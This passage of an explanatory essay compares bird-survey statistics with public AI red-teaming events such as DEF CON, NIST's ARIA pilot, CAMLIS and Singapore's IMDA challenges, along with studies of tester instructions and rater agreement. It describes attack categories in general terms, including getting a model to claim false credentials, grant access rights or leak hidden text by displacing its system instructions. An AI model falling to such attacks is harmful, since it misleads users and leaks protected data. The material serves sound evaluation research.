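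A follow-up led by Johnston, *Estimates of observer expertise improve species distributions from citizen science data* (2017), found that people with higher scores reported 197 of 200 species more often. The score affected the chance of detecting a species about as much as the length of the outing did. In this study, including the score again improved predictions of what observers would report, but it changed estimates of where the birds lived only slightly.

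### Comparing BirdTrack with the British survey

BirdTrack, the British scheme similar to eBird, allows a more demanding test because a structured survey covers the same birds. In *Robustness of simple avian population trend models for semi-structured citizen science data*, Boersch-Supan, Trask and Baillie (2019) compared BirdTrack trends with those from the British Breeding Bird Survey for 141 species between 2005 and 2017. They used only complete lists from April to June, when the survey runs, and measured how often lists included each species. They adjusted for site, date, visit duration and the number of species on the list, which partly reflects the observer's skill.

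For 90 species, or 64%, the yearly changes in BirdTrack were significantly correlated with those in the survey's counts. Agreement was best for widespread species and for those whose numbers had changed a lot. It was worse for:

- rarer species
- species with small or uncertain population changes
- species that nest in colonies
- larger birds, to some extent

BirdTrack showed a significant increase for 22 species that were declining or had no clear trend in the survey, and a significant decrease for 26 species that were increasing or had no clear trend in the survey. For eight of these 48 species, both trends were significant but in opposite directions. For example, BirdTrack showed the Willow Warbler increasing and the Peregrine Falcon decreasing, while the survey showed the reverse. BirdTrack's long-term changes were also smaller, on average about two-thirds the size of the survey's, although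 this varied widely between species.

The Little Egret, Cetti's Warbler, Red Kite and Ring-necked Parakeet increased much more in the BirdTrack data than in the survey. All four had colonised or recolonised the country fairly recently and were spreading. Boersch-Supan and colleagues suggest that even complete lists may over-represent novel species. Red-teamers might likewise concentrate on a type of failure that has just been in the news.

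A measure can be more informative when observers miss some birds. The 29 most common species were present in so many survey squares that the proportion of occupied squares hardly changed, even when the number of birds did. BirdTrack's reporting rates still rose and fell with the number of birds, probably because its users often miss common birds but miss them less when there are more. If a red-teaming organiser records only whether each session found a failure, the proportion of sessions that did can't show that the model is getting worse once nearly all of them find one. Counting the failures in each session can still show this.

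Differences in skill probably don't explain most of BirdTrack's failures. The models allowed for effort and, roughly, for skill, but not for how people choose sites. If birdwatchers visit a new reserve because it has rare terns, reports of terns will rise however well the analyst corrects for observer differences. The survey's own trends are also an imperfect standard, because the official model includes terms for sites and years but not observers.

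BirdTrack's trends are least reliable for rare species, for which its large number of records would be most useful. Before deciding whether to trust a species' BirdTrack trend, an analyst would also need to know how common the species was and how fast its population was changing, and that information usually comes from a structured survey. Boersch-Supan and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of data in one model. *Model-based integration of citizen science data from disparate sources* did this for 26 farmland birds in Germany and obtained more precise trends.

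### What an AI exercise would have to log

Tester differences can reverse a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose that tester B finds failures 2.8 times as often as tester A, and that the new version fails half as often as the old one. Ignoring random error, 100 attempts by each tester on each version would give:

| Failures found in 100 attempts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
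| Tester A | 10 | 5 |
| Tester B | 28 | 14 |

If A tests only the old version and B tests only the new one, the organiser sees failures rise from 10 to 14 and concludes that the new version is 40% worse. If both test both versions, each finds half as many failures in the new version as in the old, and the difference between the testers no longer distorts the comparison.

To make the same kind of correction as the bird analysts, the organiser would have to log:

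- A stable identity for each tester. A code number is enough, but the tester must keep it from one event to the next.
- Each session, with its date and its place in the tester's history, so that an analyst can estimate how much people improve after their first session.
- The time spent and the number of attempts in each session.
- Attempts that failed to produce a failure, including conversations that the tester gave up on.
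- The task and the exact model version, with several testers on each combination and some of the same testers on more than one version.

With these data, an analyst could fit a close relative of the Link–Sauer model:

log(expected failures) = log(attempts) + task + model version + tester + first-session effect + noise

The last item on the list is easier to arrange for chatbots than for birds. Fifty people can test the same version on the same task in the same hour, but a group that size at a roadside stop would frighten the birds and copy each other's records. An organiser could give everyone a few shared tasks and assign the rest at random. The shared tasks would show how the testers differ, and the others would broaden the coverage.

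Correcting for differences between testers is harder at a one-day event. If everybody takes part only once, the analyst can't estimate how much people improve between sessions. The organiser can still compare two versions of a model fairly if each person tests both in random order. Comparing the results with last year's event is safe only if some of the same people return or the organiser includes last year's model again.

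The formula also assumes that a good tester is better by the same factor on every task and version. That may be less true of chatbots than of birds. A tester might rely on one trick that the new version blocks, or be excellent at finding bad medical advice and poor at finding leaks of private data. With enough testers on each task, an analyst can check this assumption and estimate separate tester effects for different kinds of failure.

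An expertise score based on how many failures someone usually finds has a similar weakness, because a person who has tested only models that fail often will look like an expert. The organiser should therefore calculate scores from the shared tasks, or at least adjust for which models each person has tested, as Kelling and colleagues adjusted for habitat.

The tester term in the formula combines skill at provoking failures with skill at noticing them. Reviewers can separate the two by checking full conversations for failures the tester missed. Testers who provoke many failures but report few of them may need clearer instructions about what counts as a failure. More practice with the model may help those who report every failure but provoke few.

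## Public red-teaming events from DEF CON to Singapore

Organisers of large public red-teaming events have published only part of the information an analyst would need to correct for differences between testers. The events since 2023 also differed in whom they admitted, what testers had to do and who judged the results.

### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

The first large event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, White House official Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that develops ways of evaluating AI. They offered contestants eight language models, built by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

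According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people took part, including 220 students. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, about eight each.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a Jeopardy-style contest, in which players pick tasks from a board and score points for completing them. The tasks dealt with false information, privacy and harm to society. In one, listed in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, contestants tried to make a model claim a qualification it did not have, such as a therapist's licence. In another, the model played a systems administrator, and contestants tried to talk it into giving them access rights.

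Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which is less than two and a half minutes per task. Contestants who wanted points had good reason to start with the easy tasks, so the number of successes on a task depended partly on how easy it looked. But the organisers counted all the conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong, so analysts have a denominator for calculating success rates.

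Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. In their April 2024 report, the organisers wrote that the models tended to accept false premises in users' questions. For example, someone who asks why an event happened may get a confident explanation even if it never took place.

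ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* notes that the report did not claim to settle how common such problems are. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, an organiser of the contest, warned in Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) that public red-teaming could not replace other measures. The contest also covered only text, not images, sound or video.

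The challenge returned to DEF CON in 2024 in a form that *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, called "less flashy and more procedural". According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a cash reward, they had to show that the public needed to know more about OLMo's purpose, capabilities or possible harms. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their submissions and decided how to change the model's documentation. Because the organisers had changed the model, the task and the rewards, nobody can tell from the two events whether models had improved.

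### NIST's three everyday tasks

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a public exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol online, and that 457 people did.

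The testers had three tasks:

- get a television guide to reveal plot spoilers
- get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, such as a recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to
- get a travel planner to state false information or propose an impossible trip

NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides* call these "proxy scenarios". For example, spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so members of the public could try to extract a secret without harming anyone if they succeeded.

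NIST (2025) published the pilot report a year later. Under the report's definition, a system breaks its rules if it either releases something it should withhold or withholds something it should release. A television guide that refused to discuss any programme would therefore fail, so a system can't appear safe just by refusing every request.

Kennedy and colleagues say the public tested three models, but Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in their summary of the NIST pilot, count seven applications from five organisations. Both numbers may be right, because an application is a product built around a model.

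NIST kept the conversations and asked each tester in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks had taken, and how often it was obvious that the application had broken a rule. The answers to the last question give a rough idea of detection probability. Testers could also report harmful results outside the task, so NIST could learn about problems it had not listed.

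Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), trained assessors, rather than the participants, judged the conversations. Seven annotators worked on 508 conversations. In the main set of verdicts on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times (15%), even though they could read the whole conversation.

The 508 conversations came from three kinds of test, so the verdicts don't give a success rate for red-teaming. Besides the adversarial testers, NIST had ordinary users try the same tasks without attacking the application, and it also sent each application a fixed list of prompts. It combined the annotators' labels with the users' and testers' own impressions into a risk score from 0 to 10. It published three examples:

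| Risk score | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each describes a different application doing a different task. Within a column, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores above it. Red-teaming produced the highest of the three scores only for the travel planner, so an organiser relying on red-teaming alone would have given the other two applications lower risk scores.

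The scores also depend on who assigns them. Ordinary users rated the television guide at 5.00, while annotators rated ordinary use of it at 3.58, and the table gives the average of the two. On the annotators' labels alone, red-teaming scored slightly higher than ordinary use, at 3.75, which reverses the order in the table. The scores also cover qualities such as the usefulness of the answers, so a score of 3 does not mean that the application failed 30% of the time.

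### The follow-up at CAMLIS

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name ran an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The testers came from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST exercise, who were about the top 7% of those enrolled.

Four model owners had applied to have their products tested. The products were office software with built-in generative AI that could, for example, answer questions about documents or make videos from text. The testers worked in two teams. They tried to produce failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks, then assessed whether the list was useful for red-teaming.

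A participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, describes people working together to find weaknesses, with government officials and engineers from AI companies nearby. Sharing ideas helps participants discover weaknesses, but it means their successes are not independent.

According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 people found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards in two days, but the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues' paper explained the design but gave no counts. The results suggest that skilled people could find many weaknesses quickly, but we can't tell whether these products were worse than others without knowing the number of attempts and the severity of each failure.

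### Singapore's search for cultural bias

Later in 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on an exercise about cultural bias in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains that most tests of bias reflect North American and Western European concerns. A model that avoids American racial stereotypes may still repeat Indian caste stereotypes, and an American tester would probably not notice them.

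In November, 54 people, mainly experts in language, society and culture, came to Singapore. Partner institutes in each country had helped to choose them. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) shows that Japan sent six people from universities and research institutes. An online round in December had 308 participants from seven countries.

Before the event, the experts gave examples of stereotypes from their own countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants chose caste, religion and gender. South Koreans included physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice there often works against the young. IMDA then set five categories for everyone: gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, social class, and an open category for problems specific to one country.

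Each country's testers used three of four models. The models had code names so that a company's reputation would not influence the testers. They did the tasks once in English and once in a regional language. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users, not as hackers, because it wanted to know whether bias appeared in everyday use.

One tester in Singapore asked a model for a conversation between three men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug offences. The model gave each man a name from a different ethnic group, and the tester objected that the names matched local stereotypes about each group's vices. A foreign reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with the story.

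When testers saw a biased reply, they flagged it and explained why. For the first round, each country appointed an annotator who knew the regional language, and staff linked to IMDA scored the English replies. The annotators had half a day of training, including practice on borderline cases. They accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged replies from the first round and 1,887 of the 3,104 from the online round, about 60% in each round.

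Some flagged replies were hard to classify. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, a model suggested looking in cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Other testers forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever was mentioned first. IMDA suggests reversing the order to see whether the answer changes.

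Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators had too little time and disliked having to label every reply as either harmful or not harmful. IMDA concluded that it should have had several people review each regional-language reply. The published acceptance rates don't measure how often two annotators would have agreed.

### What the Singapore percentages measure

In the first round, annotators accepted 49.2% of flagged replies in English and 67.2% in regional languages. These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with testers' flags, not how often models gave biased answers. IMDA misstates this when it writes that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion or ethnicity in English produced a biased answer. That figure is 115 of 207 flagged replies.

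Annotators accepted 408 English replies and 927 regional-language replies as failures, but IMDA did not publish how many replies testers read without flagging, so the failure rates can't be calculated. If testers had read 1,000 replies in English and 2,500 in regional languages, the rates would have been about 41% and 37%, and English would have had the higher rate despite having fewer failures.

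IMDA takes the results as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, but acknowledges that testers' language skills affected the results. Two features of the exercise's design could also explain them. Different people judged the English and regional-language replies, so the regional annotators may have been more willing to accept a complaint. Testers could also reuse prompts from the English task in the regional one, so they may have started the second task already knowing what worked.

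IMDA also says that models did worse in every other language than in English, except for Mandarin and Hindi. It gives no percentages for individual languages, so readers can't see how large the gaps were.

The exercise could have made a much fairer comparison. For the regional task, IMDA asked testers to enter the same prompt side by side in English and in their own language, but its headline figures do not use these pairs. If one bilingual annotator had judged both replies in each pair without knowing who had flagged them, the number of prompts that failed in only one language would have been good evidence about the safeguards.

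The scoring system affected other results. IMDA reports that 86.1% of accepted failures took a single prompt. But testers earned three points for a failure after one prompt, two after two prompts, one after three, and none after four or more. IMDA chose this scoring because it wanted short examples for a later benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The result shows that single prompts can produce biased answers, but it doesn't measure how often biased answers in normal use appear after one prompt.

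Gender bias made up 26.1% of accepted failures, more than any other category, and 25.8% of flagged replies. Annotators accepted flags for gender bias at almost the same rate as flags in general, so gender came first mostly because testers flagged it most often.

IMDA calls the findings "indicative signals" and says that it can't compare the four models directly, because testers gave them different prompts. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that people who know a culture well can get biased answers about it from these models by asking ordinary questions. The models date from 2024, so even this may not hold for current ones. The benchmark that IMDA planned to build from the data could help check, because anyone could put the same questions to each new model.

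### A second Singapore round and other later events

The Singapore challenge returned in January 2026 with a different subject. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a three-hour contest in which more than 80 invited testers from 14 countries tried to make mock AI applications leak secret information. They had seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. Each tester had to extract a unique piece of hidden text and submit it exactly, so the organisers could check an answer without anyone having to judge whether it was harmful.

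IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts this time. It sorted the attacks into four broad types:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intention of a request through differences between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the system divides up text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appealing to social or cultural norms | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Using context to displace the system's instructions | 46.28% | 47.25% |

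Results in regional languages were much worse on one type, a little worse on another and about the same on a third, while results in English were worse on appeals to social norms. This is better evidence than the 2024 percentages, because the tasks matched and the totals included failed attempts. The comparison is still imperfect, because a tester who solved a task in one language could try the same idea in the other, and someone stuck on a hard task could add dozens of failed attempts to the total.

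The rates also come from trained testers attacking applications the organisers built for the contest, not from ordinary users of real products. Because the second round tested for data leaks and used mostly different models, it can't show whether the bias found in 2024 had become less common.

Smaller events have continued. The Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes a workshop at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety, where participants tested a chatbot therapist and a history assistant. NIST has since moved towards prize contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers one that a NIST centre ran with the security company Gray Swan.

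### How much the designs can support

The five main exercises answer different questions, partly because of who took part and partly because of what the organisers published about effort.

| Event | Who could take part | Tasks | Published effort | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Hackers and the public at the convention | Contestants chose from 21 | All conversations; 50-minute sessions | Certain failures are possible |
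| NIST 2024 | Adult US residents | Organisers set three | Number of annotated conversations | How an application's risk scores differ under attack and in ordinary use |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Top scorers from NIST's exercise | Organisers set products and risk categories | Length of the event | Skilled testers can find weaknesses in these products |
| Singapore 2024 | Chosen experts, then online participants | Organisers set five categories; testers wrote the prompts | Flagged replies only | Ordinary questions can produce biased answers |
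| Singapore 2026 | Invited testers | Organisers set seven in each language | Success rates over all attempts | How often trained testers' attacks on mock applications worked |

None of these designs can support a claim that a model is safe. If 2,000 people fail to find a dangerous answer in 50 minutes, such answers may be rare, or the testers may have been looking for something else. The designs can't support a ranking of companies either, unless comparable testers spend comparable time on the same tasks with each model.

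When a company's own staff decide which reports count, as at DEF CON in 2024, they know the product well but have an interest in rejecting embarrassing reports. The annotators in the NIST and Singapore exercises had less reason to protect a product but had to make difficult judgements. The 2026 contest avoided both problems by testing something a computer could check, but that approach would not work for most kinds of bias or bad advice.

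Nobody has yet repeated one of these exercises with the same protocol on a new version of the same model. The later DEF CON and Singapore events used new targets and new rules, and the CAMLIS exercise tested different products from those in the NIST pilot. Organisers may prefer new subjects because they attract participants and reveal new failures, but the results then cannot show a trend.

### The case for inviting the public

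Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team can't cover the full range of possible harms. Its members may be too alike, may know too much about the system, or may rely on the company's own list of harms. General lists of harms also miss what a particular society considers offensive or dangerous. A public exercise can draw on a whole country's knowledge, and smaller companies that can't afford a red team can use the results.

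Participants in the Singapore workshops named problems, such as caste and prejudice against young people, that a standard American bias test would probably have missed or measured badly. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, says in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody had anticipated.

Open enrolment does not produce a cross-section of the country. NIST's exercise admitted any adult resident, and the organisers invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers, among others. People with no interest in AI, or no time, were unlikely to enrol. A varied group is enough to discover failures, but not to estimate how often they affect the public.

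The organisers also have a political argument. Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies and civil society to help decide what companies test for. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise treats public events as a way to raise awareness of how AI systems fail and to give communities' concerns more weight. An event can do this without producing reliable statistics. But the public has more influence when it helps define the harms, as Singapore's experts did, than when it only competes on tasks others wrote.

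### Security theatre

Critics worry that such events are mainly security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues ask in the title of a 2024 paper whether red-teaming generative AI is a silver bullet or security theatre. By then the US government was relying heavily on red-teaming, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned eight times. Kennedy and colleagues cite Feffer's paper and agree that red-teaming is no silver bullet, but they see better public exercises as part of the answer.

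Majumdar and colleagues (2025) say that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the problems it finds, decides which are most serious, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), warns against confusing red-teaming with safety benchmarking and says that securing AI systems is never finished. A company that advertises its participation in a public event as proof of safety ignores both warnings.

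By Majumdar and colleagues' standard, DEF CON's 2024 event had an advantage over the 2023 event because the judges could change the model's documentation in response to a good report. But better documentation warns users about a failure without removing it. Singapore planned to turn its 2024 data into a benchmark, so those findings would also have a use after the event. The 2026 applications were mock-ups, so there was no product to fix, and any benefit depends on developers applying the lessons elsewhere.

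Publicity does not mean that a red-teaming event is only for show, just as it did not spoil the BTO's surveys. The 2023 challenge needed publicity to attract more than 2,000 testers, and it gave government officials data they did not have before. It would be a stronger sign that an event was for show if the organiser announced the number of participants but never explained what happened to their reports.

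The CAMLIS exercise had the opposite problem. If The Decoder's account is right, skilled testers found 139 weaknesses, but the results were not made public. The companies may still have fixed some of the weaknesses, since their engineers could learn about them directly. But other developers could not check their own products for the same weaknesses, and the public could not find out whether anyone had fixed them.

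## Experiments on instructions and on judging harm

So much changed from one public event to the next that we can't tell how much the instructions or the judges affected the number of failures found. Other researchers have studied instructions and judges separately, changing one and keeping everything else the same.

### How instructions differ

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts. Human testers carried out 38 of them, and the other 190 used AI systems as testers. The researchers found thirteen ways in which the instructions varied. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

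- the testers' expertise, their role and their incentives
- the system under test and how testers reach it
- what testers may not do
- limits on time or attempts, and whether everyone works at the same time
- the format of reports and how someone evaluates them

Instructions for red-teaming exercises run from a single line to more than 500 words. Sessions last from 30 minutes to two weeks, and payments to human testers range from $38 to $2,000. One organiser asked people to make the AI "behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may therefore have almost nothing in common.

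### Testing 45 sets of instructions

To measure the effect of instructions, Feffer's team took five real texts written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then acted as the tester, making 100 attempts with each version against each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyse. Another AI model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

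The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad risk | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Narrower risk | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| One specific harm | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
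| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With a definition of harm | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without a definition | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

Examples made the largest difference. Attempts succeeded about 50% more often when the instructions included them. Definitions of harm were associated with a success rate about a fifth lower. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures, but short ones did better after adjusting for the other differences.

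Specificity had the smallest overall effect, and its direction depended on the type of harm. More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was highest with the most specific instructions and lowest with the middle level.

The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. To study examples and definitions, they compared texts that already had them with texts that didn't. Two of the five original texts contained examples, and two contained definitions. Even if examples made no difference, the two texts with examples would have a one-in-ten chance of being the two most effective. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the texts may explain part of these results.

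In the test of specificity, changing the level of detail also changed the harm. For autonomy, the broad version named loss of autonomy in general, the middle one named misuse of copyright, and the specific one asked for a long passage from a particular novel. A lower success rate for the specific version may reflect strong safeguards against copying novels rather than a problem with specific instructions.

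The researchers repeated the work with an unnamed leading commercial model. When it was the target, attempts succeeded less often, and instruction length no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.33), although length had been the strongest predictor for the other five models. When it wrote the instructions and attempts instead, the differences for examples and definitions were in the same direction as before, but they were not statistically significant (p = 0.08 and 0.18) when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five original texts. Without that allowance, they were significant, but the analysis then treated thousands of attempts based on five texts as nearly independent evidence about examples and definitions.

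The experiment is therefore good evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence about which of their features are responsible. Feffer's team also estimated the effects of changing the target model and the kind of harm. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

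### What this means for a protocol

Suppose one organiser reports a 22% success rate for model A and another reports 14% for model B. The two reports would not show that A is less safe, because success rates in this experiment differed by that much between instructions with examples and instructions without them. Organisers who want to compare models, or versions of one model, have to keep the instructions the same and publish them. The BTO keeps its survey instructions the same for a similar reason.

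Some organisers keep their instructions secret because the instructions could help people misuse a model. Feffer's team suggests that these organisers at least describe their instructions using the thirteen features.

Fixed instructions also limit what testers find. If the instructions never mention bad financial advice, few reports of it may mean only that few people looked for it. An organiser could give some testers the same instructions every year to measure trends, and give others new instructions to look for new problems.

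All the testers in the experiment were AI agents, so the size of the effect on human volunteers is unknown. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that the wording of a problem changes people's decisions, and studies of paid online workers have found that clear instructions and examples affect their work. But people may skim long instructions, ask the organiser what a sentence means, or get bored and try something else. The results for definitions may apply especially poorly to people. Feffer's team suggests that a formal definition may trigger the refusals that AI agents learn in safety training, and human testers have no such training.

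A public event could measure the effect on people by randomly assigning two versions of the instructions. The organiser would need about 430 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for examples. The real number would be higher because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, but contestants at DEF CON in 2023 held more than 17,000 conversations.

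### STAR's generated assignments

An earlier project tried to control where human testers searched. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave each tester at Google an assignment that a program had put together from a list of options. It specified:

- the rule that the tester should try to make the model break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
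- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the group of people concerned

Testers chose their own topic within these limits. Because the program combined the options at random, the organisers could decide in advance how much attention each rule and group received, much as BTO decides how many squares to draw in each region.

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one model, and 286 people judged the conversations. Many did both, for a total of 313 participants. Google paid them by time so that they had no reason to rush.

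Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR conversations with those from DEF CON and an earlier Anthropic project by sorting samples from all three into 20 clusters of similar content. The three largest clusters in the STAR sample matched the assignments, covering bias about women, racism and medical topics. They contained 56% of that sample's conversations, compared with 52% for the three largest clusters in Anthropic's sample and 43% for those in DEF CON's. These results show that assignments can direct people's searches, but they don't show that assignments produce a wider spread.

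The random combinations also showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests of race and gender would have missed this, because overall the model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race or one gender than another.

Two people judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their verdicts. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and members of the group concerned usually judged those about hate speech or stereotypes. If the two verdicts were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict, and the organisers kept all three verdicts.

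Outsiders also judged some of the conversations about particular groups, to test whether the matching mattered. Members of the group judged that the hate speech rule was broken in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper gives two different combined figures for outsiders, 30% and 39%, although 41% for each rule should give about 41% overall.) Matching testers to the group they were asking about made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. An organiser who has few members of a group available should therefore probably ask them to judge conversations rather than act as testers.

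STAR assignments had at most five conditions because people can keep only so many in mind. Expert testers may find these conditions restrictive. The organisers couldn't recruit enough people from some groups, such as non-binary people.

Weidinger's team compared STAR with existing datasets rather than running the same exercise with and without STAR's methods, and they called for controlled experiments. The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues is a controlled experiment on instructions, but it has no human testers and doesn't test matched raters or the third verdict.

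### How often people agree about harm

In Anthropic's earlier project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 red-teaming attempts by 324 paid workers. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered harm complex and subjective. Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then rated a random sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale.

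The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 30% of answers harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" 9% of the time and both say "harmless" 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of answers. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

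Kappa was 0.32 for the tester and three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement. The improvement without the tester suggests that people judge their own attempts a little differently than others do, which is a reason not to rely on volunteers' own counts of their successes.

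STAR's raters had a written safety policy but didn't agree much better. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. Some raters thought a story containing a stereotype broke the rule, and others didn't. Raters also disagreed about whether to blame the model when a tester had tricked it into a harmful answer. A more detailed policy could settle both questions.

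### Different raters, different verdicts

A panel of two or three people is too small to show whether disagreement follows a pattern. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and asked each of them to judge the same 350 conversations. In each one, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. A second set has 990 conversations and raters in India and the United States.

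Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question made the rater's verdict on the conversation "unsafe". Overall, 33% of verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

A safety expert had also judged each conversation, and other experts had checked the verdict. The expert verdict differed from that of most raters for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and most raters said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. An organiser who replaced the experts with a vote of ordinary users would therefore have reported far fewer failures for the same answers.

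Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed how verdicts varied with raters' backgrounds. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 (59%) called this unsafe. The proportion was 70% among the 23 Black raters and 36% among the 25 White raters. The researchers connect the difference with the history of racist violence against Black Americans.

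They chose this conversation as an illustration. The groups are small, so the gap of 34 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 61 points. A gap like this would still matter to an organiser who relies on a few raters. If the percentages hold for the wider population, a panel of three White raters deciding by majority would call the answer unsafe about 30% of the time, and a panel of three Black raters about 78% of the time.

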